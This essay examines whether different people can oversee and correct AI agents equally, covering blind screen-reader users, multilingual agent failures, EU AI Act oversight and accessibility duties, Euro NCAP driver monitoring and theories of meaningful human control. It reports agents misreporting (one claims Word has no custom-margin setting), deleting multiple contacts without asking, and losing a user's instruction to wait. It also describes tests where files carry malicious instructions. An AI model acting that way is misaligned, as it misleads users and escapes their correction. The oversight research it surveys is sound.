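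An agent restricted to the keyboard might be easier for a screen-reader user to follow, but in this test it would also have made many more mistakes for the user to catch. Newer models may have narrowed the difference. Even if they have, removing the mouse doesn't make an agent work like a blind person. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that the models missed the finer points of how people use assistive technology. They did not test whether blind people could supervise a keyboard-only agent better.

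A less drastic approach leaves the agent's methods unchanged and gives its user a better account of them. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people spent three weeks using OLLA, a program that let them use a screen reader to give an agent commands, follow its progress and review its actions. They issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, mostly for their own everyday work.

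The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands. In another 34%, it got through an average of 68% of the necessary steps but didn't finish. A blind user may then have to work out which parts of a document the agent has changed. In one case, the agent failed to find Microsoft Word's setting for custom margins and reported that there wasn't one. A sighted user could have spotted the setting on the screen, but someone relying on the agent's report might have given up.

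More capable models will make fewer of these mistakes, but they may still choose a flavour of sparkling water the user doesn't want. Users also won't give an agent important work unless they are confident they can supervise it. Some of OLLA's users avoided tasks involving banking, passwords or personal documents, and some stopped asking for certain kinds of help after repeated failures, so the 52.5% success rate covers only the tasks they were willing to delegate.

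## Correcting an AI system in a language it handles less well

When someone types a correction that isn't on an agent's list of stop phrases, the language model has to interpret it, and models do this better in some languages than in others. *LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that received the same shopping request, including a price limit, in English and in Bengali. In English, it applied the shop's price filter and chose a suitable item. In Bengali, it found the right kind of product but skipped the filter and chose one that broke the limit.

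### Why the language makes a difference

The most obvious cause is that models learn from text, and far more text is available in English than in Bengali or Amharic. Researchers call languages with little digital text "low-resource". The effect can be extreme in robots. *Beyond English* (2026) tested models that turn written instructions into movements, and some did little better with non-English instructions than with no instruction, probably because the models they were built on lacked multilingual data.

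Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to check with the user before risky steps. If most of the training examples are in English, this caution may not carry over fully to other languages. Any such loss is hard to measure, because a model that ignores a warning in Telugu may simply have misread it.

Another cause is that software tends to split text in less common languages into more tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on the same tasks in 23 languages. On one set of everyday tasks, such as ordering food, the models processed 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens in low-resource languages as in English, over a similar number of turns.

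Conversations in these languages therefore reach the model's length limit sooner. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents reached the limit in up to 44% of Hindi runs, 34% of Japanese runs and 20% of Chinese runs. Compaction, the step in which Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait, could also come earlier for someone writing in Hindi.

Many agents also translate into English internally. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) had models plan tasks in 41 languages by listing the tools they would use. Even when the task was in Hindi script, about 99% of the models' reasoning was in Latin characters. When told not to use English as an intermediate step, the models complied less than 1% of the time. Translation can introduce errors that English speakers don't face.

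The language also changed which steps the agents planned. For four of the models, plans for the same task in two languages were only 71–73% as similar as two plans in one language. Even these figures overstate the similarity, because plans for unrelated tasks agree more than half the time by chance. A different plan isn't necessarily worse, but a safeguard tested only on the English steps may not cover the Hindi ones.

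Many corrections depend on the word "not", which models seem to handle fairly well across languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that multilingual models translate negation reliably, and that six open models represent it in much the same way in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The details of a request are more easily lost. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues, 2026) found that plans that didn't match the request made up a larger share of agents' failures in less well-resourced languages. Some plans had the wrong person or thing, and others changed or omitted a date. An agent might therefore understand "don't delete" but lose track of which emails it applies to.

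### When a user's instruction conflicts with another

An agent that reads emails and web pages will come across text that contradicts its user. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tested 13 models across six languages to see whether they obey the higher-priority instruction when two instructions conflict. The study divided each model's score with a conflicting instruction by its score without one, so a low result reflects trouble with the conflict rather than a general weakness in that language.

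GPT-5 scored above 95% in every language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71% when the higher-priority instruction was in English, but 56–60% in the other five languages. Qwen3-30B did best with Chinese, not English.

The language of the conflicting text matters too. The table gives average scores when a user's instruction contradicted text returned by a tool, such as a web page.

| | Tool text in English | Tool text in Hindi |
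|---|---|---|
| User writes in English | 54.6% | 64.8% |
| User writes in Hindi | 59.7% | 55.9% |

Models were generally better at ranking two conflicting instructions when these were in different languages, perhaps because the change of language helps to distinguish them. A Hindi speaker whose agent reads English web pages may therefore have slightly more control than an English speaker does when a page's instructions conflict with the user's.

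A correction replaces something the same user said earlier. Multi-IF, a test that *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes, comes closer to testing this. It contains 4,501 conversations in eight languages, in which the user makes a request and then changes the requirements twice (*Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, 2026). But the changes concern the style and format of writing, so the test can't show whether a model would stop deleting files when told to.

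### Agents that delete, book and buy

Caciolai and colleagues tested seven models on tasks in simulated apps such as email and a calendar. Six of them ran on OpenClaw, the software Yue had used. The tasks were in English and ten other languages, and a model passed a task if any of its three attempts succeeded. Every model did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points on average. The table compares English with the average of the other languages for three of the models.

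| Type of task | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out instructions | 88.1% → 78.8% | 81.2% → 67.1% | 66.2% → 56.1% |
| Adapting to changes | 75.6% → 73.0% | 58.8% → 51.4% | 51.2% → 48.9% |
| Handling ambiguous requests | 71.6% → 59.7% | 41.4% → 31.8% | 44.4% → 30.4% |

The small gaps in adapting to changes are encouraging, since a correction also requires an agent to change its plans, but adapting to new circumstances isn't the same as obeying a new order. The gaps were larger for ambiguous requests, where the agent should often ask the user before acting.

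One such request was "Delete my contact from the US", when the user had two American contacts. In all three English attempts, Claude asked which one to delete. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, it deleted both every time. Caciolai and colleagues classify this as a translation fault, because those languages don't need an article or a plural ending, so the translated request could refer to one contact or several. But a Japanese speaker might well write the same sentence and lose both contacts. An agent that always asked before deleting more than one item would avoid the problem in any language.

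Allowing three attempts also understates the gap for an overseer who has time for only one. Claude's gap was 9.1 points with three attempts and 14.0 with one. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to translation errors in the test and 10% to faulty grading.

Monjur and colleagues tested agents on six specially built websites, including a shop and a railway booking service. The table shows the share of tasks completed by four of the eight models.

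| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |

The first three models are almost equally good in English, but their scores in Urdu range from 68% to 82%. Someone choosing an agent by its English results could easily pick the wrong one for an Urdu speaker.

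The language of an agent's tools, policies and records also affects how well it serves users. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested agents serving simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Average success was 62% in English and 61% when only the conversation was in one of five Asian languages. It fell to 51% when the tools, policies and records were in that language too, ranging from 45% in Thai to 58% in Mandarin. A Thai customer might therefore be able to correct an agent fairly well if the company keeps its records in English, but less well if it keeps them in Thai.

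The simulated customers also made more serious mistakes outside English, so the agents were not the only source of error. But the agents' most common errors were skipping a required action, breaking a guideline and misreading the task, any of which could make a correction fail.

None of these tests measures how often a correction takes effect in each language. To measure this, researchers could start an agent on the same task in several languages, send an equivalent correction at the same point, and record whether the agent followed it before taking its next irreversible step.

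### The safety institutes' joint test

In 2025, an international network of government AI safety institutes tested agents in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each language, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information.

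In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful and the agent should have refused. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. Other requests were vague or unintentionally risky, such as a request to send information to someone who shares a name with other contacts. A safe agent would usually ask which person the user meant.

The larger model behaved safely in 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14–35%. Across both models, the rate in English was about 40%, only slightly higher than in other languages, and only the larger model was safer in English. There was no consistent pattern across languages and types of risk. These results are evidence against the idea that safety training works in English and fails in all other languages, though the models were often unsafe in English too.

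Each model attempted each task only once, and three tasks amount to about two percentage points, so the test was too small to detect modest differences. Some failures were technical. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, and inconsistent translations of the tools caused more errors in other languages.

The network's earlier *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) tested models in conversation rather than as agents. Seah and colleagues report that even the worst category in that exercise had a higher pass rate than the best agent results. The models and tasks differed, but a model that answers safely in someone's language may still act unsafely when it has tools.

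### Reading the agent's messages in a second language

To correct an agent, its overseer also has to understand its explanations, warnings and requests for approval. Agents don't always write these in the user's language. In low-resource languages, the five models Kuang and colleagues tested used the right language from start to finish in 82–90% of runs. In a sample of the lapses, 91% of the switches were to English.

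In one set of tasks, the English mostly appeared just before the agent used a tool, in remarks such as "Let me check the weather now". That remark is harmless, but an overseer most needs to understand a warning just before the agent acts.

Other models switched language far more often. In the joint test, one of the two agents replied to Telugu tasks in Telugu only about half the time. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on problems in five non-English languages. With 16 tries per problem, the model solved 90.6% of the problems, but gave a correct answer in the right language for only 35.7%. Telling it which language to use didn't reliably help.

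These tests measured which language the systems used, not how well people understood it. Someone who reads English easily may have no trouble, but a slower reader might still be working through a warning when the agent acts, or approve a request without noticing a mistake in it.

Translating the request isn't always enough either. A Japanese version of "Delete these contacts?" might not show whether the agent is about to delete two contacts or two hundred. The agent could instead list the names and the total, which would be clearer in any language.

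Companies may also use a second model to check the agent, but that model can have the same weakness. In the joint test, two models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human reviewers in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. Both generally disagreed with the reviewers most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually more lenient. An automated checker might therefore miss more errors in some of the languages where users most need its help.

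### Whether newer models have closed the gap

For simple instructions, the gap between languages is now small in some of the best models. *IFMTBench* (2026) tested models on translation tasks with extra requirements, using instructions in seven languages. Performance in the best and worst instruction languages differed by 26.9% for a very small model but only 3.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *IndicIFEval* (2026) found that larger models, and models that reason before answering, had smaller gaps between English and 14 Indian languages. Performance in Hindi was close to that in English.

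Older tests may also have exaggerated the problem. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) found an accuracy gap of 25–35% between high- and low-resource languages, but it also found that machine-translated test questions understated models' accuracy by 7–22%. In *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026), models did about equally well with instructions in English, Spanish and Chinese, but their success fell by about 11 points when they had to reply in Spanish or Chinese.

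The results for agents are less encouraging. GPT-6 Luna's gap between English and Urdu was 15.6 points, compared with 9.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and its gaps for Hindi and Bengali were also wider. Only Amharic improved, and only slightly. When Caciolai and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3.5, English led the other languages by 8.1 points in the smallest model and 12.7 in the largest. The relative gap narrowed a little, because the other languages rose from about 55% to 60% of the English score.

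Speakers of low-resource languages can see progress even when the gap persists. In Kuang and colleagues' test, Qwen3.7-Max completed 40.1% of tasks in low-resource languages and 45.8% in high-resource languages. Qwen3.8-Max completed 44.7% and 51.2%, respectively. The newer model did nearly as well in low-resource languages as the older one did in high-resource languages, but the gap stayed about the same.

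### Translating everything into English

If models work best in English, developers could translate every message into English before the agent reads it. This has helped some models. *MaXIFE* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo followed instructions better in English than in languages with fewer resources, but there was little difference between English and French or Italian. GPT-3.5 Turbo is old, and many newer agents already translate for themselves. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, requiring agents to translate made their plans more consistent across languages, so a separate translation step might still help.

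Translation can also lose the detail that a correction depends on. In one task from Caciolai and colleagues, the user asked about "cities I booked a cab to this month". The Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian versions dropped the word "to", and the agent included a city where the user had only been picked up.

Translating into English, rather than from it, can also introduce errors. The Japanese request to delete a contact doesn't specify whether it means one person or several. An English translator has to choose between "contact" and "contacts", and the agent then receives a definite instruction with no sign that the number was a guess.

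Names also have to match the user's files. Kuang and colleagues translated 40 agent tasks into Chinese, including the records the agents needed. When they translated each piece of text separately, 8 tasks had mismatched names or other broken references. Adding a shared list of translations and several rounds of checks reduced the number to one, but used more than three times as many tokens.

Pahuja and colleagues tried a less drastic remedy, in which the agent keeps the original request and adds a structured summary of it. The summary lists the people or things involved, the sources, the dates, the steps and the form the answer should take. With GPT-5-mini, this raised average accuracy across eleven languages from 24.9% to 30.5%. If the summary were in their language, users could perhaps check it before the agent starts work.

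Translation and checking also take time. Caciolai and colleagues found that having a second model review the translations roughly doubled the time per task without measurably improving them. None of these studies measured how many seconds translation would add to a correction, but an agent that is deleting emails can delete more of them during even a short delay. The software could pause the agent as soon as its user sends any message, then translate the message before the agent continues.

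## What EU law requires of human oversight and accessibility

Designers have mostly decided for themselves who can stop an AI system and how. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns some of these decisions into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. It requires that people can oversee these systems and, separately, that the systems are accessible to disabled people. No provision expressly requires that a disabled overseer can use the stop function.

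### The rules on overseers

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, such as employers, who use it in their work. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to interrupt a system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state.

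A similar procedure could presumably be a spoken command, a keyboard shortcut or a phone call. A provider could therefore offer a control channel that suits a particular overseer, but it could also offer a single channel that some overseers can't use.

Under Article 14, providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people assigned to oversee the system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to understand its limits, notice problems, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements cover several of the steps in an override but set no time limit for any of them.

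Article 14 also leaves unclear whose abilities count. If an employer assigns oversight to a blind employee, she is one of the people the system has to enable, so the provider has arguably broken the rule if she can't find the stop button. But the provider designs the system before knowing who will oversee it. It could reply that it only has to enable a typical trained person, and that "appropriate and proportionate" doesn't mean enabling every possible overseer. The article doesn't mention disability, language or strength, so its text supports either view.

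Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act doesn't define this support, but it could include a screen reader or a colleague's help.

### Whether the stop function has to be accessible

Under Article 16(l), providers must ensure that high-risk systems meet the accessibility requirements of two older directives. The Web Accessibility Directive covers the websites and apps of public bodies. The European Accessibility Act covers certain products and services, mostly for consumers, such as smartphones, cash machines and online shops. A stop button is part of a system's interface, so requirements for the interface should apply to the button too.

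Many high-risk systems fall outside both directives, including a private company's software for ranking job applicants. Article 16(l) can be read narrowly, as only restating duties providers already have, or broadly, as extending the accessibility requirements to every high-risk system.

The law firm Hogan Lovells favours a reading closer to the broad one, describing the provision in *EU AI Act* as more than a cross-reference. The European Disability Forum, which lobbied for an accessibility rule, goes further and says in *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that no high-risk system can be deployed in the EU unless it meets the necessary accessibility standards.

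Recital 80 of the Act also supports the broad reading. It calls for full and equal access for everyone "potentially affected by or using AI technologies", and an overseer is using the system. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but don't create duties. Still, the broad reading seems more convincing, because Article 16(l) would add almost nothing under the narrow one.

Accessibility requirements would help with many of the problems that operators of other machines have had. The European Accessibility Act, for example, requires voice-controlled products to offer an alternative, and requires designers to avoid controls that need great strength or a long reach. But an accessible control can still be too slow to use. A screen-reader user might be able to operate every item on a page but have to move past forty of them to reach "Stop".

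Article 14 could fill this gap, because oversight is hardly effective if the overseer stops the system too late. On the broad reading, the Act probably requires that a disabled overseer be able to stop a high-risk system in time. This is an inference from two provisions, and a provider could contest both the broad reading and the claim that Article 14 protects each overseer.

### Dates, exceptions and missing standards

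None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them without changing the wording of Articles 14, 16(l) or 26.

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety laws (Annex I) | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

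The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the rules apply can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A provider that releases an inaccessible console in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years.

Article 14 will never apply directly to many of the systems in the earlier cases. An agent that sorts its owner's email isn't normally high-risk, so the Act would not have required Summer Yue's agent to have a better stop command. Aircraft and cars have their own safety laws, and the EU plans to add requirements to them that correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. Those articles cover human oversight but not accessibility.

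The amendment moves machinery, which includes many robots, to the same arrangement. By 2 August 2028, new rules under the Machinery Regulation must reflect Articles 8 to 15 and four later articles of the AI Act, but not Article 16, which contains the accessibility duty. A factory robot may therefore need an effective stop function without having to meet that duty. Machinery law already requires designers to allow for differences in operators' size, strength and stamina, which could help some people who struggle with heavy controls.

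For medical devices and some other products, the European Commission can limit Article 14 where product law gives equal or better protection, but the amendment gives it no such power over Articles 16 and 26.

The European Union cited late standards as a main reason for the delay. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. In July 2026 the standards for high-risk systems were still late, as were the fallback specifications and guidance. The amendment directs the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time and to request further standards that combine the AI Act with product safety laws.

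There is currently no set threshold for "effectively overseen", so the content of these standards will matter a great deal for equal control. A standard could require providers to test the stop function with people who use screen readers, have impaired speech or can't use a mouse, and to report how long each of them takes to stop the system. If a standard only requires a stop button, a provider might comply without finding out who can't use it.

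### A blind employee and an unusable console

Suppose that in 2028 a company uses AI to rank job applicants and send out rejections. One of its most experienced recruiters is blind. The system's oversight console marks doubtful decisions in red. Its "Pause" control works only with a mouse and has an unlabelled icon, so a screen reader can't announce it.

If the company makes the blind recruiter an overseer without fixing the console, she can't do the job. The company would probably breach Article 26, because she has the competence but not the necessary support. If it chooses only her sighted colleagues, its oversight may work well and appear to comply with Article 26, but she loses part of her role, and perhaps a chance of promotion, because of a fault in the software.

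Directive 2000/78, the EU's law on equal treatment in employment, limits the second option. It requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation, meaning appropriate measures that enable a disabled person to get a job, do it or advance in it, unless these would be a disproportionate burden. Article 26 of the AI Act leaves employers' other duties under EU and national law in force and preserves their freedom to organise their own resources for oversight. The company can therefore choose its overseers, but it can't rely on the Act to avoid making adjustments for the recruiter.

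The provider could make some adjustments quickly. Labelling the icon and adding a keyboard shortcut might take a programmer an afternoon. The console could also describe doubtful decisions in words as well as colour. Perhaps the best option would be to hold every rejection until an overseer approves it. The recruiter would then no longer have to catch a mistake before the email went out, and her sighted colleagues would make fewer hurried decisions too.

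The company may not be able to do all this alone. Article 26 also requires it to follow the provider's instructions for use, and a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's legal duties. Adding a keyboard shortcut is unlikely to count as a substantial modification, but a cautious company might still refuse to change the software. It would be in a stronger position if it had made accessibility a condition of buying the system.

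The conflict is harder to resolve when a stop is urgent. Half a minute's delay in pausing rejection emails does little harm, but the same delay in stopping an AI system that controls part of a power grid could be dangerous. The directive doesn't require an employer to give someone a role whose essential functions they can't perform even with reasonable accommodation. If a power company operator with the same disability as the recruiter still couldn't stop the system in time with such accommodation, the employer would have a good reason to assign someone else.

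That decision should depend on testing the individual with the adjustments in place. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the directive did not allow a Bulgarian court to exclude a blind juror from every criminal case. Overseers, unlike jurors, may have to halt a machine within seconds, but the ruling suggests that a blanket ban on blind overseers would be hard to defend.

The directive also has a practical advantage over the AI Act because it has applied for about two decades. The recruiter could rely on it even if the console were an older model that the provider can still sell under the amendment. Her claim would be against her employer, though, and the provider is the company best placed to repair the console.

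### What the data protection guidance asks for

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published practical advice on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025*, in September 2025. It covers automated decisions in areas such as welfare, lending and recruitment, whether or not they involve AI. It expressly avoids interpreting the law, so a provider that ignores it doesn't necessarily break any rule.

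The guidance asks for an interface with a "clear, intuitive, and accessible design". Overseers should receive control early enough to think and react. The screen should not overload them with information, and its language should be simple but include necessary detail. Even the colours used to display a decision can encourage people to accept it too quickly. Overseers also need a real means of overriding the system and must be able to use it without fearing consequences from their employer.

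The advice on interfaces uses the word "accessible", but it is mainly about reaction time, mental effort and clear language, and it doesn't mention disabled overseers. A console could do well on all three and still have a button that a screen reader can't announce. The guidance does recommend adapting training to people with different levels of experience and knowledge.

One of its examples shows that people may struggle to override a system even when it lets them. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser who used a screen reader and needed longer to read each case would presumably have found it even harder to override the result.

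The EDPS also suggests ways to check whether oversight works. In airport security, software sometimes inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image to see whether the screener notices, then gives immediate feedback. An employer could insert fake errors into an AI system's output and record whether each overseer stopped the system in time. This would measure almost directly how effectively each person can override the system. However, an employer could misuse the results to remove slow overseers when it should be fixing the console.

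Another suggestion is to have two people review critical decisions, either one after the other or independently. This could be a useful fallback, as long as the second reviewer doesn't depend on the same inaccessible console.

### Euro NCAP's tests across different drivers

Car safety testing offers a more specific model for accounting for differences between people. Euro NCAP, a voluntary safety rating (ETSC, *Euro NCAP*, 2026), awards points to cars that monitor their drivers. A camera typically tracks the driver's head and eyes, and the car warns the driver or intervenes if they look away for too long or fall asleep. The driver isn't giving a command, but the system still has to work with many different faces and bodies.

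To earn any points for driver monitoring, a manufacturer must show that its system works across the whole of each range listed in Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), version 1.2.

| Characteristic | Range the system must cover |
|---|---|
| Age | From 16–18 to 80 |
| Sex | Male and female |
| Stature | From a 5th-percentile woman to a 95th-percentile man |
| Skin tone | Types 1 to 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale, from lightest to darkest |
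| Eye opening | 6 to 12 millimetres between the eyelids |

Monitoring must also work when the driver has a long beard or wears a face mask. It may fail when the driver has a fringe over the eyes or wears a hat, very dark sunglasses or thick eyelash make-up, but the car must then alert the driver within ten seconds. A similar rule would be valuable for voice controls. If a robot's stop detector couldn't recognise its user's voice, the user would find out before the arm started moving.

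The same protocol covers ordinary controls. Drivers must be able to operate the horn and hazard lights with a physical control they can find by touch. A manufacturer may propose an alternative without moving parts, but it must respond to any driver, including one with cold, calloused, scarred or wet fingers. Where the protocol accepts voice commands, for instance to make a phone call, the car must also offer another way to do the same thing. Manufacturers who ignore these rules lose points but can still sell the car.

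The testing is less thorough than the list of ranges suggests. Manufacturers supply most of the evidence in a dossier. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) gives indicative numbers of participants for testing whether a system detects distraction. These include two people for each pair of skin types, one from the shortest 5%, one from the tallest 5% and one with an eye opening of 6 to 8 millimetres. The number for people under 18 is zero, although the protocol's age range starts at 16–18.

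Groups this small can easily leave out people the system serves badly, as in the robot-arm test with three participants. The guidance also averages detection rates across people, which can hide gaps between them. For most kinds of long distraction, the indicative rate is 80%. A system could reach that by detecting 95% of distractions in the four people with lighter skin and only 50% in the two with the darkest.

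Independent laboratories then check a sample of the manufacturer's claims. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the test driver wears a randomly chosen accessory in each warning and intervention test. The driver's characteristics must fall within the required ranges, but laboratories don't have to repeat the tests with drivers from both ends of each range, so a laboratory could apparently do all its checks with one man of average height.

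Even so, Euro NCAP's list is far more specific than Article 14. It specifies which people a manufacturer's system has to work for, whereas US aircraft rules set one force limit for all pilots. A standard for AI oversight could similarly list ranges of vision, hearing, speech, hand movement and language. It couldn't reuse Euro NCAP's list unchanged, because none of the driver characteristics on it is a disability. The standard could also require a minimum success rate for each person tested, since an average can conceal a system's failures for some people.

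Such tests would involve sensitive information about people's health. The 2026 amendment allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, won't work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A provider might be able to use this rule to find out whether its voice control misses more commands from people with dysarthria. But for most systems the rule permits such checks but doesn't require them, and even for high-risk systems the Act doesn't specifically require a provider to compare how well different overseers can stop the system.

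## What meaningful human control requires when operators differ

The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight but sets no threshold for it. Several theories address this gap by explaining when a person really controls an automated system, and under all of them, having someone present isn't enough. They offer less guidance on cases where two people do the same job but only one can stop the machine.

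### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted people to stay in control of, and responsible for, decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave it a philosophical definition that also covers civilian machines. They began with a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Their definition extends both requirements from one person's mind to a system of people and machines.

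Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. Whether it does so depends on what it would do in other circumstances as well as what it has done so far. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A stop detector can have the same flaw if it responds to "stop" only in voices like those it was trained on. Tests with those voices would all succeed, and the flaw would appear only when someone with a different voice needed to stop the machine.

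The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while the commanders feel responsible but overestimate what it can do. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so the weapon isn't under meaningful human control. The same could happen with a voice-controlled robot if its developer knows which voices it fails to recognize but the employer who buys it doesn't.

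Neither condition guarantees that the person on duty can stop the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system has to follow. A system can sometimes disregard its operator and still be under meaningful human control if it follows the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or lawmakers. A single designer who understands the system and accepts responsibility can satisfy the tracing condition.

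Whose reasons are relevant is a moral question, and the answer depends on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a healthcare robot should respond more to its user's distress than a commercial service robot should. When a robotic arm brings a cup to a user's mouth, probably no one's reasons for stopping it matter more than the user's.

They also argue that operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but didn't may be responsible for an accident that the system later made unavoidable. Designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult. It seems to follow that operators should be able to try a stop control, with their own voice or hands, before anyone relies on them to use it.

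### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that an overseer can do this only if they meet four conditions. The table lists these conditions, with examples of how two people in the same role might differ.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | What it depends on | How two people might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
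| Causal power | An action that changes the outcome | The control and the person using it | Only one is strong enough to turn a wheel |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and how to avert it | The display, the training and the person's senses | Only one can see a red warning |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The person's state and the design of the job | Only one stays alert through a dull night shift |
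| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk | The person's aims and the duties of the role | One wants to catch errors, the other to meet a quota |

None of the four conditions depends on the system alone. A button gives causal power only to someone who can reach it and press it in time. An employer cannot supply all four by creating a role, because a job description can give someone the authority to stop a machine but not the ability. The role does determine how fully a person must meet each condition, because some jobs involve greater risks or allow less time to react.

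Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition applies to the whole system, and anyone suitable in the chain of people behind it can satisfy their tracing condition. A robot could therefore meet both conditions while its overseer lacks causal power. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mainly want to prevent harm for which nobody is responsible. Sterz and colleagues want to know whether a particular overseer can prevent harm, so their four conditions are the better guide to unequal control.

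Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call overseers effective if they are effective enough for the context, but don't try to say how much is enough. They also assume that overseers have some basic knowledge, such as how to operate a computer. Their 16 examples of things that help or hinder oversight include training, exhaustion and time pressure, but not strength, speech, eyesight or language. They don't present the list as complete, but a designer who used it as a checklist could overlook most of the differences that mattered in aircraft, robots and software agents.

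### Adequate on average

An invented case helps to compare three possible standards for "enough". Suppose a hospital uses robots to carry meals and laundry, and 20 trained supervisors take equal turns watching them on camera. The supervisor on duty stops a robot by saying "stop" into a headset. Nineteen of the supervisors stop the robot in time on 99% of attempts. The twentieth, Marta, has dysarthria after a stroke and succeeds on 60%. The hospital considers a 95% success rate adequate.

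The average across the 20 supervisors is 97%, so the headset is adequate by that standard. The best argument for judging by the average is that a collision hurts a patient just as much whoever is on duty, so the hospital should choose the design with the fewest failures. Suppose the only alternative were a button that worked 96% of the time for everyone, including Marta. The button would be adequate for all 20 supervisors, but 4 stops in 100 would fail, compared with about 3 in 100 by voice. If the hospital looked only at its worst-served supervisor, it would pick the button, which is the more dangerous design.

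But Marta would account for about two thirds of the failed stops while working only one shift in 20. If a robot heads for a patient during her shift, there is a 40% chance that her command won't stop it in time, and the good results on other shifts don't help that patient.

Designing for an average person has failed in practice too. *Ability-Based Design* (Wobbrock, Gajos and colleagues, 2018) describes how the US Air Force measured 4,063 pilots after the Second World War to design a cockpit for the average one. Lieutenant Gilbert Daniels then compared the pilots on ten of the most important measurements and found that none were close to average on all ten. As a rough illustration, if 40% of pilots were close to average on each measurement and the measurements were independent, only about one pilot in 9,500 would be close on all ten. Crashes declined only after the Air Force introduced adjustable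 cockpits that fit pilots from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

### Adequate for every person assigned

A stricter standard requires adequate control for each person who does the job. The headset fails this standard because it doesn't give Marta adequate control. The case for the standard is that she is the only overseer during her shift, so if she can't stop the robots, the hospital lacks effective oversight then. The standard also fits the four conditions, which apply to a particular person.

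Checking that each supervisor can reliably stop an AI system takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a supervisor succeeds at least 95% of the time, a hospital would need to see 59 successful stops in a row, assuming the attempts are independent. For a success rate of at least 99%, it would need 299. Testing 20 supervisors to the 95% standard would take 1,180 stops, which is feasible for a delivery robot but not for a rare emergency in an aircraft.

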